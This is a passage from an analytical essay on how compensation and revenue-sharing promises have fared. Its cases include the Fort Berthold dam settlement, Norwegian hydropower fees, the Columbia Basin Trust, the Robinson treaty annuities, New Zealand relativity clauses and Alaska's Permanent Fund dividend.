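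In the *Three Affiliated Tribes and Standing Rock Sioux Tribe Equitable Compensation Act* (1992), Congress chose the higher figure and agreed that the government had not justly compensated the tribes. The bill's sponsor, Senator Kent Conrad, later told ICT, a news outlet covering Indigenous affairs, that he had never considered the sum fair, only the best he could get. The tribes can spend the fund's interest but not its principal, the Interior Secretary must approve the programs the interest pays for, and the act bans equal payments to individual members. Families who had lost farms could benefit from a scholarship or a new clinic, but they received no direct payments from the fund.

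Conrad explained at the 2001 hearing how he got Congress to approve the money when it was rejecting new spending. The Treasury paid into the fund a quarter of the yearly receipts from power sales in part of the Missouri dam system. The tribes had to wait five years for the first interest, which kept the cost outside the period that budget rules covered. They received it in October 1997, 48 years after the original settlement.

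The same act authorized another $6 million a year for ten years, but only if Congress passed an appropriation, a vote to spend public money on a stated purpose. By 2001 it had appropriated none of the money, and Conrad told the hearing that the tribes were still owed $60 million. The text of the act is less favorable to them, because it limits total deposits from both sources to $149.2 million, which the power receipts could supply alone. Still, the deposits required of the Treasury arrived, while the money that needed a further vote did not. This is one of the cleaner comparisons available, because the same government made both promises to the same tribes under the same law.

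Hall also complained that the tribes were using the interest to do the federal government's job. The Bureau of Indian Affairs gave students about $1,900 toward tuition of nearly $5,000, and the fund helped with the rest. The act forbids agencies to cut services because of the fund, but an agency can comply by keeping its budget flat while costs rise.

GAO reports that all seven tribes that lost land to the Missouri dams obtained more compensation between 1992 and 2002. A payment that Congress meant to be final can evidently be reopened, but this took tribal governments that still existed half a century later and had Senate allies and consultants. Tenants who had scattered across Chicago had no organization that could later make the same claim.

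### Norway's hydropower municipalities

Norway has made hydropower companies share their gains for more than a century. Since 1909 its law has required license holders to hand over up to 10% of the power they gain by regulating a river, according to a consultation paper from the Norwegian government. The power goes mainly to the municipalities where the plants stand, at a reasonable price, and the original aim was to secure their ordinary supply. Companies also pay yearly license fees. These are meant to compensate municipalities for general harm that nothing else covers and to give them part of the value created, according to *Konsesjonsavgifter og konsesjonskraft* (2002) from NVE, the Norwegian water and energy regulator.

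A municipality can sell its entitlement and keep the difference between the market price and the price it pays, so its income can grow a great deal but is unsteady. Kvikne.no's *Konsesjonskraft 2025* (2025) describes a municipality that receives about 49 gigawatt-hours a year, puts 10% of the income into a fund for culture and sports, and spends the rest on running the municipality. If it paid 12 øre per kilowatt-hour and sold at 50, it would earn 18.6 million kroner a year. If the market price then fell 60%, to 20 øre, its income would fall 79%, to 3.9 million.

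The terms leave companies little discretion. In a license published by NVE, the power entitlement depends on the increase in water power, so a company can't reduce it by paying a management fee to its parent. The company must start paying fees when it begins using the regulated water, which an outsider can check. It must meet these conditions to keep operating lawfully, and it depends on a river it can't move, so Vernon's obsolescing bargain works in the municipality's favor.

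As with Hampton's fuel charity, the benefits go to whoever lives in the place, so the fees add to compensation for individual losses but don't replace it.

### The Columbia Basin Trust

The Columbia River Treaty between Canada and the United States took effect in 1964. Canada built three dams that stored water for flood control and power generation downstream, and their reservoirs displaced about 2,300 people in British Columbia. The province sold the first 30 years of its share of the extra power generated in the United States for a single payment. As the 30 years neared their end, residents organized to claim part of the future revenue for the region, according to a history published by the Columbia Basin Trust.

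They won an organization with its own capital. According to Columbia Basin Trust's *Our Story*, the province provided C$250 million to build power plants, rights worth C$26 million to expand two dams, and a C$45 million endowment. It also paid C$2 million a year toward running costs until 2010. The Trust built plants with Columbia Power, a province-owned company, and the two split the income equally (Columbia Power's *Columbia Basin Trust*).

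The Columbia Basin Trust reports C$105 million in benefits to the region in 2025–26. The C$81 million in grants and initiatives is the more useful figure, because the rest includes business loans and property investments that the Trust expects to earn back. The C$81 million equals a quarter of the original C$321 million in capital, or about 13% after adjusting for inflation. Later deals contributed to this growth. For example, Mining and Energy reported that the Trust and Columbia Power agreed to buy the other 51% of the Waneta Expansion plant for C$991 million.

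The Trust depends on hydropower for about 83% of its revenue (Columbia Basin Trust's *2023/24* service plan). It is also not fully independent of the government. The B.C. government's *Columbia Basin Trust* page describes it as a Crown corporation, meaning the government owns it, and the responsible minister sends its chair a letter setting out priorities. The legislature could rewrite the Trust's founding act, but taking back power plants that fund some 2,700 local projects a year would be hard to do without the public noticing.

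Although the Trust pays out every year, the province's main contribution was a lump sum, which grew because the Trust used it to buy part of the industry whose dams had flooded the valleys. The Fort Berthold tribes also received capital in the 1990s, but their money stayed in the Treasury earning interest, and the law capped the deposits regardless of how much the dams earned. A lump sum can therefore grow, provided that the recipients can afford to invest it and are free to choose an investment that grows.

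### The same money as a lump sum and as a share

Suppose the 200 valley families can choose between 100 today and a share that pays out every year with no end date, starting with 5 after one year. The payments either stay level or grow by 3% a year. Each year, there is either a 1% or a 5% chance that the company stops paying for good before making that year's payment. The families could earn 4% a year by investing safely, and all figures are adjusted for inflation. If *g* is the growth rate and *d* is the yearly chance that the company stops paying, the share is worth 5(1 − *d*) ÷ [1.04 − (1 + *g*)(1 − *d*)] today.

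| | 1% yearly chance of default | 5% yearly chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 99 | 53 |
| 3% growth | 244 | 77 |

The lump sum is worth 100 in every case. The share is worth far more if it grows and the company is reliable, but with a 5% yearly risk of default, it is worth less than the lump sum even with steady growth. At that risk, there is only a 21% chance that the company is still paying after 30 years, compared with 74% at a yearly risk of 1%. With 3% growth, the families should prefer the share only if they estimate the yearly risk at below about 3.7%, or below about 1% without growth.

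The table also leaves out the effect of growth on default. The larger the payment, the more the company saves by stopping it, as with Alaska's dividend. If a drafter negotiates faster growth without stronger enforcement, the families may end up with the 77 in the table rather than the 99.

The value of the promise also depends on how long the recipients can wait. More than half of the 244 comes from payments after the first 30 years, when many of the people originally displaced will have died. A tribe or a municipality can count on being there to collect them. For a 60-year-old farmer who can't count on living that long and needs a house by winter, the promise of 244 may be worth less than 100 in cash.

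The families can combine an upfront payment with a share. If they take 50 now and half the share, the package is worth between 76 and 172, so they give up some of the best outcome to avoid the worst. The first payment should at least cover what they must replace immediately, such as homes, land and tools, and the share can be added to it. At Fort Berthold, that would have meant paying the full cost of moving before the water rose and giving the tribes a permanent share of the dam's power.

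## Setting the amount: treaty payments in Canada and New Zealand

A promise of continuing payments can include a rule for setting later amounts or leave them to the promisor. Two Canadian treaties of 1850 left the amount mostly to the promisor, and the yearly payment has been $4 a person since 1875. Two New Zealand settlements of the 1990s contain a formula, under which two Māori tribes have received hundreds of millions of dollars on top of what they first received.

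### The bargain of 1850

The Anishinaabe are an Indigenous people of the upper Great Lakes. In the 1840s the colonial government began licensing mines on their land north of Lake Huron and Lake Superior, although it had no treaty with them. In November 1849 about 100 Anishinaabe, led by Chiefs Shingwaukonse and Nebenaigoching, protested at a mine at Mica Bay. The governor general ordered the chiefs' arrest but also told the government to make a treaty, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024).

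William Benjamin Robinson negotiated for the Crown (the state). Under other treaties of the time, the Crown paid about $10 a person each year. Robinson's budget was too small for that, probably because the colony was in financial crisis and officials thought the land was worth little. A government commission had suggested solving this problem by paying a low annuity (a yearly payment) and raising it if anyone found new wealth in the territory. No earlier treaty had linked an annuity to the future value of the land.

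Shingwaukonse asked three times for $10 a person. Robinson refused each time and warned that chiefs who didn't sign would get nothing for their people. Shingwaukonse signed after seeing that the other Lake Huron chiefs had accepted. Each group received £2,000 immediately. The Lake Superior group also got £500 a year, about $1.60 for each of its 1,240 members, and the Lake Huron group got £600 a year, about $1.70 for each of its 1,422. In return, the two groups ceded more than 100,000 square kilometers but kept reserves to live on and the right to hunt and fish.

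The augmentation clause, as lawyers now call it, promised that the annuity "shall be augmented from time to time" if the land ever produced enough for the government to raise it "without incurring loss". The amount for each person was not to exceed £1, then worth about $4, "or such further sum as Her Majesty may be graciously pleased to order".

The same clause allowed for a cut. If a group shrank to less than two thirds of its 1850 size, its annuity would fall in proportion. For the Lake Superior group that meant fewer than 827 people, which anyone could establish by counting. Working out whether an increase was due meant adding up what the Crown earned and spent on the territory, and only the Crown had the accounts. The treaties did not require the Crown to publish them, and they set no date for reviewing the annuity.

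### Why the annuity stopped at $4

The Anishinaabe did enforce part of the promise. After years of demands from the chiefs, Canada raised the annuity to $4 in 1875. The chiefs then petitioned for arrears, arguing that the land had produced enough for an increase well before 1875. They won, but the beneficiaries did not receive the first payments until 1903. The treaties had named a figure of £1, or $4, so the chiefs could say exactly how much was missing up to that amount, but they had no particular sum to demand beyond it.

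The arrears took so long to settle because two governments had replaced the one that made the promise. When the colonies formed a federation in 1867, Ontario took over the land and its revenues, while the new federal government paid the annuities. Each argued that the other owed the increase. The dispute went to arbitrators, then to the Supreme Court in 1895 and the Privy Council in London in 1897. Both courts held that the promise gave the Anishinaabe no claim on the revenue from the land, and the debt fell mainly on the federal government.

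This arrangement was bad for the Anishinaabe. The federal government would have had to fund any further increase with money from outside the territory. Ontario had the money but could say that the annuity was not its responsibility, and it never kept separate accounts for the treaty lands. The Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Red Rock First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026) also records Ontario's acknowledgment that $4 was once generally considered the maximum.

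Parliament then made it much harder to test that view in court. From 1927 to 1951, the Indian Act made it an offense to raise money from First Nations people to pursue a claim, unless the government consented. A community with little money could not easily hire a lawyer without contributions from its members. Until 1963, anyone who wanted to sue Ontario for damages also generally needed the province's permission.

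The ban lasted only 24 years. The annuity had already been frozen for 52 years when the ban began, and the Lake Superior group did not sue until 50 years after it ended. The Lake Huron group sued in 2014. Legal costs were a lasting obstacle. At $4 each, the Lake Superior group's 16,259 members receive about $65,000 a year in total. Their lawyers asked the governments for $113 million in costs, which equals more than 1,700 years of those payments. The law was also unfavorable until the Constitution Act of 1982 recognized treaty rights and later judgments required the Crown to act honorably in carrying out treaties.

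The long absence of lawsuits is therefore poor evidence that the Anishinaabe were content. The Yellowhead Institute, a First Nations-led research center, describes more than a century of attempts to make the Crown honor the treaties.

### What inflation does to a fixed sum

The frozen annuity has also lost value to inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, $4 will buy after 150 years what about 21 cents bought at the start, though this figure depends heavily on the inflation rate.

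| Yearly inflation | What $4 is worth after 150 years | Payment needed to match the original $4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 cents | $18 |
| 2% | 21 cents | $78 |
| 3% | 5 cents | $337 |

The $10 that Shingwaukonse wanted would have lost value just as quickly. After 150 years of 2% inflation, it would buy only what about 51 cents bought at the start. The higher payment would have been a better deal for his people for a few decades, but it could not have protected their descendants because the amount was fixed.

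Indexing, or raising a payment in line with prices, would have solved that problem without giving the Anishinaabe any share of the mines and forests. An indexed annuity would now be $78 a person, or about $1.3 million a year for the whole Lake Superior group (middle row of the table). At trial, Ontario argued for reading indexing into the treaties, but Justice Hennessy refused because the augmentation clause was already meant to deal with inflation. Indexing would have helped the beneficiaries a little, but it could also have saved the province from a much larger debt. A promise to share gains needs both protection from inflation and a rule for sharing growth.

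Other First Nations are now asking for indexing. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* on treaty annuities describes a case under Treaty 1, an 1871 treaty in Manitoba. The trial ended on February 27, 2026, and the court had not ruled when officials wrote the note.

### What the Supreme Court ordered in 2024

By the time the Robinson case reached the Supreme Court, both governments admitted that they had broken the promise, but they still disagreed with the Anishinaabe about what the promise was. Justice Hennessy had read the clause as capping only the part of the annuity paid to individuals. On that reading, the chiefs and their communities were also entitled to an uncapped collective payment that had to reflect a "fair share" of the Crown's net revenue from the land.

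The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reading. It held that the treaties provided a single annuity, which the Crown had to raise to $4 as soon as it could afford to. Above $4, the treaties promised no particular sum, because the words about what Her Majesty might be "graciously pleased to order" gave the Crown discretion. The judges pointed out that a two-part annuity would have been unprecedented, and that a colony in financial crisis was unlikely to have accepted an unlimited obligation. They also noted that the Crown had never paid communities and individuals at the same time, which is weaker evidence because the Crown decided how to make the payments.

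The Crown's discretion still has limits. From time to time it must consider whether it can afford an increase. If it can, it must decide honorably, liberally and justly whether to grant one and how large it should be. Courts can review the decision. Unlike the Hampton trustees, who must put their charity's interests first, the Crown does not have to put the Anishinaabe's interests first, because it must also weigh the needs of everyone else it governs.

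The Court required the Crown to pay for past years. The Crown had plainly been able to afford more than $4 since 1875, and the Court said that refusing an increase now would be "patently dishonourable". Rather than calculate damages themselves, the judges gave the Crown and the Lake Superior group six months to negotiate. If they failed to agree, the Crown would set the amount and explain it, and the lower court would review both the amount and the process.

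The Court reasoned that a judge who named a sum would be exercising a discretion that the treaties gave to the Crown, and that a negotiated result was more likely to repair the relationship. The objection is that this let the Crown make the first decision about how much it owed, even though the Court itself said the Crown had "lost the moral authority to simply say 'trust us'". Court review made the Crown give reasons, but the judge had to uphold any amount within a range of honorable results, even if she would have chosen a higher one.

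### How two governments arrived at $3.6 billion

The Lake Huron group had already agreed in June 2023 to settle its claim for past breaches for $10 billion, half from each of the two governments. A court approved the deal in February 2024. The Lake Superior group went on with its trial, where it claimed $126 billion.

After the Supreme Court's ruling, the group met government negotiators for months. The negotiators repeatedly declined to commit to anything, arguing that this would restrict their ministers' discretion. They also would not tell the chiefs whether the Huron settlement mattered to the amount. In December 2024, each government offered $1.5 billion. The group asked for $35.7 billion in January, and two days of mediation failed. On January 27, 2025, the Crown set the compensation at $3.6 billion, half from each government, though the two governments had reached that total in very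 different ways.

| Step | Canada | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| The Crown's net revenue from the land since 1850, with interest | $11.15 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Share for the Lake Superior group | 27%, or $3.0 billion | 100%, or $2.7 billion |
| Additions | $0.6 billion, partly for the group's needs and the severity of the breach | $0.675 billion for taxes and $0.225 billion "in a spirit of generosity" |
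| Total | $3.6 billion | $3.6 billion |

The gap in the first row comes mostly from expenses, since the experts largely agreed on the Crown's direct revenue. Ontario's experts first estimated that the Crown lost $4.2 billion on the territory. They subtracted part of the cost of railways and settlers' roads, the full cost of fire patrols that also protected towns, and the cost of replanting forests in years when nobody was replanting in the territory. After the plaintiffs' lawyers challenged these figures at trial, Ontario changed its estimate to a gain of $2.7 billion, but still maintained that the land had produced no net revenue in any year after 1963. The mining company in the valley could avoid paying a share of profit by deducting expenses in the same way, which is a strong reason to base a share on sales or royalties instead.

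Interest mattered about as much. The plaintiffs estimated net revenue at $11.15 billion with interest averaging 5.3% a year, and at $56.9 billion with interest at 7.2%, the return on a mix of stocks and bonds. Over 150 years, $1 grows to about $2,300 at the lower rate and $33,800 at the higher one. At Fort Berthold, the choice of rate had nearly tripled the compensation. Drafters can prevent this dispute by stating the interest rate on late payments in the promise.

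The Ontario Superior Court of Justice upheld the $3.6 billion on February 27, 2026. Justice Hennessy relied on Canada's reasoning and criticized Ontario's. She noticed that the Lake Superior group had about 37% as many members as the Lake Huron group and was to receive 36% as much money. She wrote that this would be an "implausible coincidence" if the governments had not been aiming for equal payments per person. She criticized them for hiding this aim from the chiefs, but found no bad faith and accepted the aim as reasonable.

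Other goals were possible. Ontario estimated that the Lake Superior land was a quarter as productive as the Lake Huron land, so dividing the money by productivity would have given the Lake Superior group $2.5 billion. That group calculated that it needed $6.06 billion to narrow its income gap by as much as the Huron settlement had narrowed the Lake Huron group's. Each figure follows from a defensible idea of fairness, and because the treaties did not say which idea applied, the governments could choose.

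The Lake Superior group gained $600 million, a fifth more, by refusing the joint offer of $3 billion. Its total came to about $221,000 per member, slightly less than the Huron settlement provides. That is far more than the Crown would have paid without a lawsuit, but by Canada's own estimate, the Crown kept about 68% of the net revenue after breaking its promise for a century and a half.

More than a third of the money is in reserve for six First Nations that have not joined the treaty and still claim title to their land. They will receive their shares only when they resolve those claims and a court releases the funds. Justice Hennessy ordered the governments to add interest every year until then so that the shares would not lose value.

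### The annuity since the ruling

None of this has changed the yearly payment, which was "still $4.00" according to *2026 Treaty Day Payments* (2026), a May 4 notice to members of the Lake Huron group. The $10 billion and the $3.6 billion compensate for the past, and the governments and the First Nations still have to agree on future increases. The Government of Canada refers to negotiations with both groups but expects annuities to stay the same while it continues to work on them.

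The two governments have not agreed on how to divide future increases either, so their dispute over who pays could return. Justice Hennessy held that both have obligations under the treaties, but left the division to them because nobody yet knew what the increases would be.

The Anishinaabe can now take the Crown to court if it doesn't consider an increase, but they still have no formula for calculating one. If drafters must give the promisor discretion, they can at least set a date for each decision and an amount that falls due automatically if the promisor does nothing. Even a small automatic increase every ten years, written into the 1850 treaties, would have given the chiefs a definite sum to claim.

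### New Zealand's relativity clauses

In the 1990s, New Zealand's government was negotiating with many Māori tribes over land that the Crown had taken in the nineteenth century, often by confiscation or unfair purchase. In 1994 it proposed a limit of NZ$1 billion for all the settlements combined, which Māori widely rejected. Tribes that settled early also had to worry that the government would later abandon the limit and pay other tribes more.

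Waikato-Tainui, whose land the Crown had confiscated in the 1860s, settled in 1995 for NZ$170 million. Ngāi Tahu, the main tribe of the South Island, agreed to the same sum in 1997. Both protected themselves with a relativity clause, which requires the government to top up their settlements if the total for all tribes exceeds NZ$1 billion in 1994 values. Waikato-Tainui's share is 17%, the ratio of NZ$170 million to NZ$1 billion, and Ngāi Tahu's is about 16.1%.

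If *T* is the total value of all settlements in millions of 1994 dollars, Waikato-Tainui's top-ups should add up to 0.17 × (*T* − 1,000). No top-up is due until *T* passes 1,000. If *T* reaches 1,500, Waikato-Tainui is owed $85 million and Ngāi Tahu $80.5 million, minus any earlier top-ups. The government then converts these sums into current dollars. If one 1994 dollar is worth two dollars on the day of payment, the tribes receive $170 million and $161 million.

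Using 1994 values protects both sides from inflation. The tribes' top-ups keep their value, and rising prices alone cannot push the total over the threshold. The government has no discretion over the percentages and does not have to decide whether it can afford to pay.

The total passed the threshold in 2012, and the government paid about NZ$70 million to Waikato-Tainui and NZ$68.5 million to Ngāi Tahu. In 2017 it paid them roughly another NZ$190 million and NZ$180 million, respectively. By then the top-ups had exceeded the original NZ$340 million, though the dollar had lost some of its value since the 1990s. Governments led by both main parties made these payments, more than 15 years after other ministers had signed the agreements.

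Even with the formula, the tribes and the government disagreed about which spending on later settlements counted toward the total, and took the question to arbitration. This dispute was much narrower than the one in Canada, because a decision on each item would settle the amount. But an item worth NZ$100 million in 1994 values adds NZ$17 million to what the government owes Waikato-Tainui, so a government has a reason to describe part of a settlement as something else.

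A drafter should also specify whether the top-ups count toward the total. If they don't, every NZ$100 million for another tribe costs the government NZ$33.1 million in top-ups. If they do, each top-up leads to another, and the extra cost rises to about NZ$49.5 million. Either way, the clauses make it more expensive for the government to be generous to the tribes that settle last, who had no say in them.

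The comparison with Canada does not prove that the formula was responsible for the payments. Waikato-Tainui and Ngāi Tahu were large, well-organized tribes, and the government wanted their settlements to serve as examples for others. Their original terms were modest compared with the value of the land they had lost, and the formula preserves that shortfall because it ties their payments to what other tribes receive. A rise in the value of the confiscated land earns them nothing unless the government pays other tribes more.

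## Choosing the legal form: the Alaska Permanent Fund and its dividend

A formula protects beneficiaries only if the promisor has to follow it. Alaska's dividend, the model for several proposed AI dividends, has a formula as exact as New Zealand's relativity clauses, but the state has not paid the full amount since 2015. Much of the reason is that the dividend is set out in an ordinary statute. The state's oil fund, by contrast, is in the constitution, which lawmakers cannot change without a vote of the people.

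### Two promises in two kinds of law

In 1969 Alaska sold oil leases on its North Slope for $900 million and spent the money on infrastructure and social programs. When work began on a pipeline that would bring in far more, Governor Jay Hammond proposed saving part of the revenue for future generations. His proposal required a constitutional amendment, because Alaska's constitution forbids dedicating revenue to a special purpose. Its framers had wanted lawmakers to weigh all programs against one another each year. Voters approved an exception in 1976 by 75,588 to 38,518, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Our History*.

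The amendment puts at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into a permanent fund. The state may use the money saved, or principal, only for investments that produce income. To spend it, lawmakers would need the approval of two thirds of each chamber and then a majority of voters. The amendment does not mention a dividend, and it sends the fund's income to the general fund, the state's main account, "unless otherwise provided by law".

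The Legislature created the dividend later, in a 1980 statute that would have paid people more the longer they had lived in Alaska. The US Supreme Court struck down the statute in 1982 for violating equal protection. The Legislature switched to equal payments, and residents received $1,000 each that year. They qualify by living in the state for a full year. (Congress had settled Alaska Native land claims separately, in 1971.) Johnston (2026) reports in *Fiscal Policy*, from a forum held by the civic group Commonwealth North, that someone who qualified every year has collected about $54,000.

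### From oil royalties to a dividend

The fund has two accounts. Royalties go into the principal and stay there. Interest, rent and profits from investments sold go into the earnings reserve, which the Legislature can spend by a simple majority vote. In June 2026 the principal stood at $73.7 billion and the reserve at $18.2 billion, including gains on unsold investments, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *September 2 2026 APFC Board of Trustees Ethics Audit Cybersecurity Committee Meeting* (2026). Over the preceding year, the principal received $535 million in mineral revenue, the reserve received $8.2 billion in income, and the state withdrew $3.8 billion.

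The statute sets the dividend in three steps:

1. Add up the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years and take 21% of the total.
2. Set aside half of that for dividends.
3. Divide the result by the number of eligible residents.

Each dividend is 0.105 × *Y* ÷ *N*, where *Y* is the fund's income over five years and *N* is the number of residents. The average annual income is one fifth of *Y*, so residents as a group get slightly more than half of an average year's income.

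The governor requested $2,365.9 million for 2026, or about $3,650 for each of roughly 648,000 people. That request implies five-year income of about $22.5 billion, because 21% of that income is $4.73 billion, and half of that is about $2.37 billion. A House committee later budgeted $2.47 billion, or about $3,800 each.

The formula adds up five years of income, which smooths the dividend but makes it slow to respond to a crisis. Income of $8.2 billion in one year adds about $860 million to the pool for each of five dividends, or about $1,300 a person per dividend. After good years in the stock market, the formula can therefore require a large dividend just when a fall in the price of oil has left the rest of the budget short of money.

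### The veto of 2016

In May 2016, with oil revenue falling, the Legislature appropriated an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker used his line-item veto to cut this to $695.65 million. Lawmakers needed a three-quarters vote to override the veto, but when they met in July they did not hold one. Residents received $1,022 each, about half of what they had expected.

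The other $666 million stayed in the earnings reserve. Angela Rodell, who then ran the corporation that manages the fund, told the Anchorage forum that the state never explained to Alaskans what the money was for. Residents could see what they had lost, but they saw no school or road in return.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment let the Legislature decide by law where the fund's income went, and that it had done so in the dividend statute. They said the money therefore moved automatically each year, leaving no appropriation for a governor to veto. The constitution's ban on dedicated revenue has an exception "as provided in section 15", the section on the fund. They claimed that it covered the fund's income as well as its royalties.

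The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, Justice Daniel Winfree (2017) explained that the exception covered money going into the fund, not money coming out. Section 15 dedicates a share of royalties. At most, it could be read as permitting other dedications, but the exception required more than permission. The plaintiffs pointed to a 1976 report by two House committee chairs listing a dividend as a possible use of the income. The judges replied that nobody in 1976 had discussed letting one legislature commit that income for all later ones. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

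The dividend had this weakness from the start. In 1980 the state's attorney general conceded that a court might require an appropriation, and according to a 1983 opinion, paying dividends without one was arguably unconstitutional. The Legislature had appropriated the money every year since 1982, apparently to be safe. This became so routine that in 1994 the Supreme Court described the transfer as automatic. But in 2006 the court let a governor veto bonuses that a statute required for older residents.

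For 34 years, then, lawmakers and governors had chosen to pay the formula amount, but to recipients this looked the same as a legal obligation. The risk that a legislature or governor will not renew the money each year is called appropriation risk. A drafter can look for it by asking whether the body making the promise can legally bind its successors. In Alaska, the answer was in a different section of the constitution from the one about the fund.

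### Sharing the draw with the rest of the budget

In 2018 the Legislature began using the fund's income for the general budget. A new law allowed it to transfer money each year from the earnings reserve to the general fund. The transfer equals a percentage, now 5%, of the fund's average market value over the first five of the previous six fiscal years. For the budget year that began in July 2026, the transfer was $4.0 billion, which implies an average value of about $80 billion.

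Lawmakers also kept the old dividend formula, so Alaska has one rule for how much the state may take from the fund and another for how much residents should get. Neither rule determines what happens when they conflict. In 2026 the formula dividend would have used 59% of the transfer from the fund, but the Legislature approved a dividend that used 17%.

The 2018 law helps keep the state from spending the fund too quickly. It also made the dividend easier to cut, because the fund now supplies more than half of the state's unrestricted revenue, and lawmakers can move money from the dividend to schools and police in the same bill.

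In the 2026 budget, for example, Governor Mike Dunleavy asked for the formula amount, as he had in all seven of his earlier budgets. An early House draft included no dividend, as a placeholder. The House Finance Committee then voted 6–5 for the full amount (Sabbatini, 2026, *First the House budget had no PFD*). Only about $1 billion of it was to come from ordinary revenue. The rest required a three-quarters vote to draw on the state's savings, and the committee's leaders said that vote would never pass.

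On the House floor, three Republicans from the minority joined the majority to remove the draw on savings, and the House set the dividend at $1,500, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). The Senate lowered it to $1,000, and negotiators added the $200 for energy costs, which brought the payment to about a quarter of what the statute called for. Because the final budget was balanced, it needed only a simple majority, and the House passed it 21–19. Paying the full statutory amount would have required a three-quarters vote in each chamber.

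A shortage of money only partly explains the $1,000 dividend. The war in Iran had pushed Alaskan oil from an average of $67 a barrel to well over $100 while lawmakers were still working on the budget. The Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote* reports that lawmakers put most of the unexpected revenue into schools, infrastructure and other programs. A full dividend would still have required hundreds of millions of dollars from savings, but lawmakers could have paid somewhat more than $1,000 by using some of the more than $100 million in new money they gave to schools.

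### What happens if lawmakers do nothing

Entrenchment means placing a rule where an ordinary majority cannot change it. Alaska entrenched some of its commitments about the Permanent Fund and left others in statute, and the two kinds have fared very differently.

| Commitment | Legal basis | If the Legislature does nothing | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the principal invested | Constitution | The money stays where it is | Kept |
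| Save at least 25% of royalties | Constitution | The state must still deposit them | Deposits continue |
| Protect the principal from inflation | Statute | No money moves | Underfunded in 8 of the 12 budget years from 2016 to 2027 |
| Pay the formula dividend | Statute | Nobody is paid | Below the formula every year since 2016 |

The transfer in the third row is less well known than the dividend. Each year, a statute calls for moving enough money from the earnings reserve to the principal to offset inflation. From 2016 to 2027 this required $17.5 billion, and the Legislature appropriated $12.8 billion. The shortfall would have been almost twice as large without an extra $4 billion in 2020. Lawmakers skipped the 2025 and 2026 transfers because they worried that the reserve would run too low to cover the state's withdrawals, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Inside the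 Principal & ERA* (2025).

The Alaska fund is a good test of legal form because the same voters and politicians were responsible for all four commitments about it. The two in the constitution held, while the two that needed a yearly vote fell short, although one of those paid cash to almost every voter and the other paid nobody. The constitution also protects less than it seems to, because it stops lawmakers from spending the principal but not from letting inflation reduce its buying power.

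The principal's legal protection may not have faced its hardest test yet. Lawmakers have little reason to ask voters for permission to spend the principal while the reserve holds billions that they can spend by a simple majority. They would have a much stronger reason if the reserve ran out during a recession.

### Did the checks create defenders?

Later research on other programs parallels Hammond's theory that dividend recipients would defend the fund. Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) argues that a program can change politics by giving people resources and reasons to organize. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) shows this for Social Security, the US pension program. The program gave older Americans more income, free time and interest in politics, and they wrote to officials in large numbers when politicians threatened to cut it.

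Alaska's voters at first behaved as Hammond hoped. In September 1999, the state held an advisory vote on using part of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget, after paying dividends and protecting the fund from inflation. About 83% voted no. Lawmakers then left the earnings out of the general budget for almost two decades. In a 2017 telephone survey of Alaskans for the Economic Security Project, a group that favors cash payments, most respondents preferred a new state income tax to losing the dividend.

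But the vote was only advisory, and in 2018 the Legislature did what voters had rejected. Electing supporters of the dividend has not secured the full payment either. Dunleavy campaigned on a full dividend in 2018 and won two terms, but the Legislature refused to pay the formula amount every year he was in office.

In the 2026 election for governor, however, the candidate who promised to restore the formula dividend lost. Republican Bernadette Wilson made that promise in her official candidate statement. Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins told KFSK (2026) that he had supported dividends of $1,000 to $2,000 in the Legislature and wanted to rewrite the formula. He had 50.8% of the vote to Wilson's 28.1% when the Associated Press called the race for him, according to Inquisitr's *Kreiss-Tomkins becomes first Alaska Democrat elected governor since 1998, AP projects* (2026). His win shows that a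 candidate for governor could openly reject the formula and win easily, though the vote was not a referendum on the dividend. The candidates disagreed about much else, and Scripps News' *Democratic gains expand as Alaska elects first Democratic governor in decades* (2026) describes a national Democratic wave.

Some people defend the dividend angrily. Will Stapp, a Republican who voted for the $1,500 figure, showed the Anchorage forum some of the messages he received afterwards, including profane and violent ones. He had voted for that figure because he thought anything higher would mean more cuts to services.

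Social Security has several advantages that the dividend lacks. It pays every month, and many retirees live on it. Congress does not have to approve the money each year, so supporters of Social Security only have to block changes, while supporters of the dividend have to win a new vote every spring. Older Americans also have a large lobby, AARP. Alaskans who want a higher dividend also send children to school, drive on state roads and pay no state income tax. A universal payment gives everyone a reason to defend it, but everyone also benefits from the public services and low taxes that compete with it.

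The size of a payment is also harder to defend than its existence, because everyone would notice a missing check, but only someone who knows the fund's income over five years can tell that a $1,000 check should have been $3,650. Politicians have cut the dividend eleven years in a row but have not dared to abolish it. Hammond's theory fits this part of the record best.

Walker came closest when he ran for governor again in 2026 and proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000, according to *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (Stone, 2026). For a resident who expected $1,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, and could safely earn 4% above inflation, the dividend would be worth $25,000 if it were certain to continue forever. It would be worth only about $10,000 if there were a 5.5% chance each year that it would stop for good. The offer would suit people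 who distrusted the Legislature that much, or who planned to leave Alaska and so lose the dividend.

### The case for a smaller dividend

A promise can fall short because of greed, but also because the money would do more good elsewhere, which is what Representative Carolyn Hall argued about the dividend at the Anchorage forum. The state constitution requires Alaska to provide schools, a university, public health and public welfare, and it does not mention a dividend. For the 2026 budget year, the state budgeted $685 million for dividends and $180 million for roads, construction and maintenance, while $2.4 billion in repairs were overdue. Hall wanted to pause the dividend until the state could afford both. Rodell noted that Texas, New Mexico and Wyoming also have large funds built on natural resources, but none pays residents a dividend.

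The best objection is that poorer families lose a larger share of their income. Cutting the dividend from $3,650 to $1,000 costs a family of four $10,600, which is 21% of income for a family earning $50,000 and 4% for one earning $250,000. An income tax could raise the same money while taking much less from the poorer family, and it would also tax people who work in Alaska but live elsewhere. Hall acknowledged research showing that the dividend reduces poverty in Alaska by about 20%, and warned that ending it without a replacement would cause harm.

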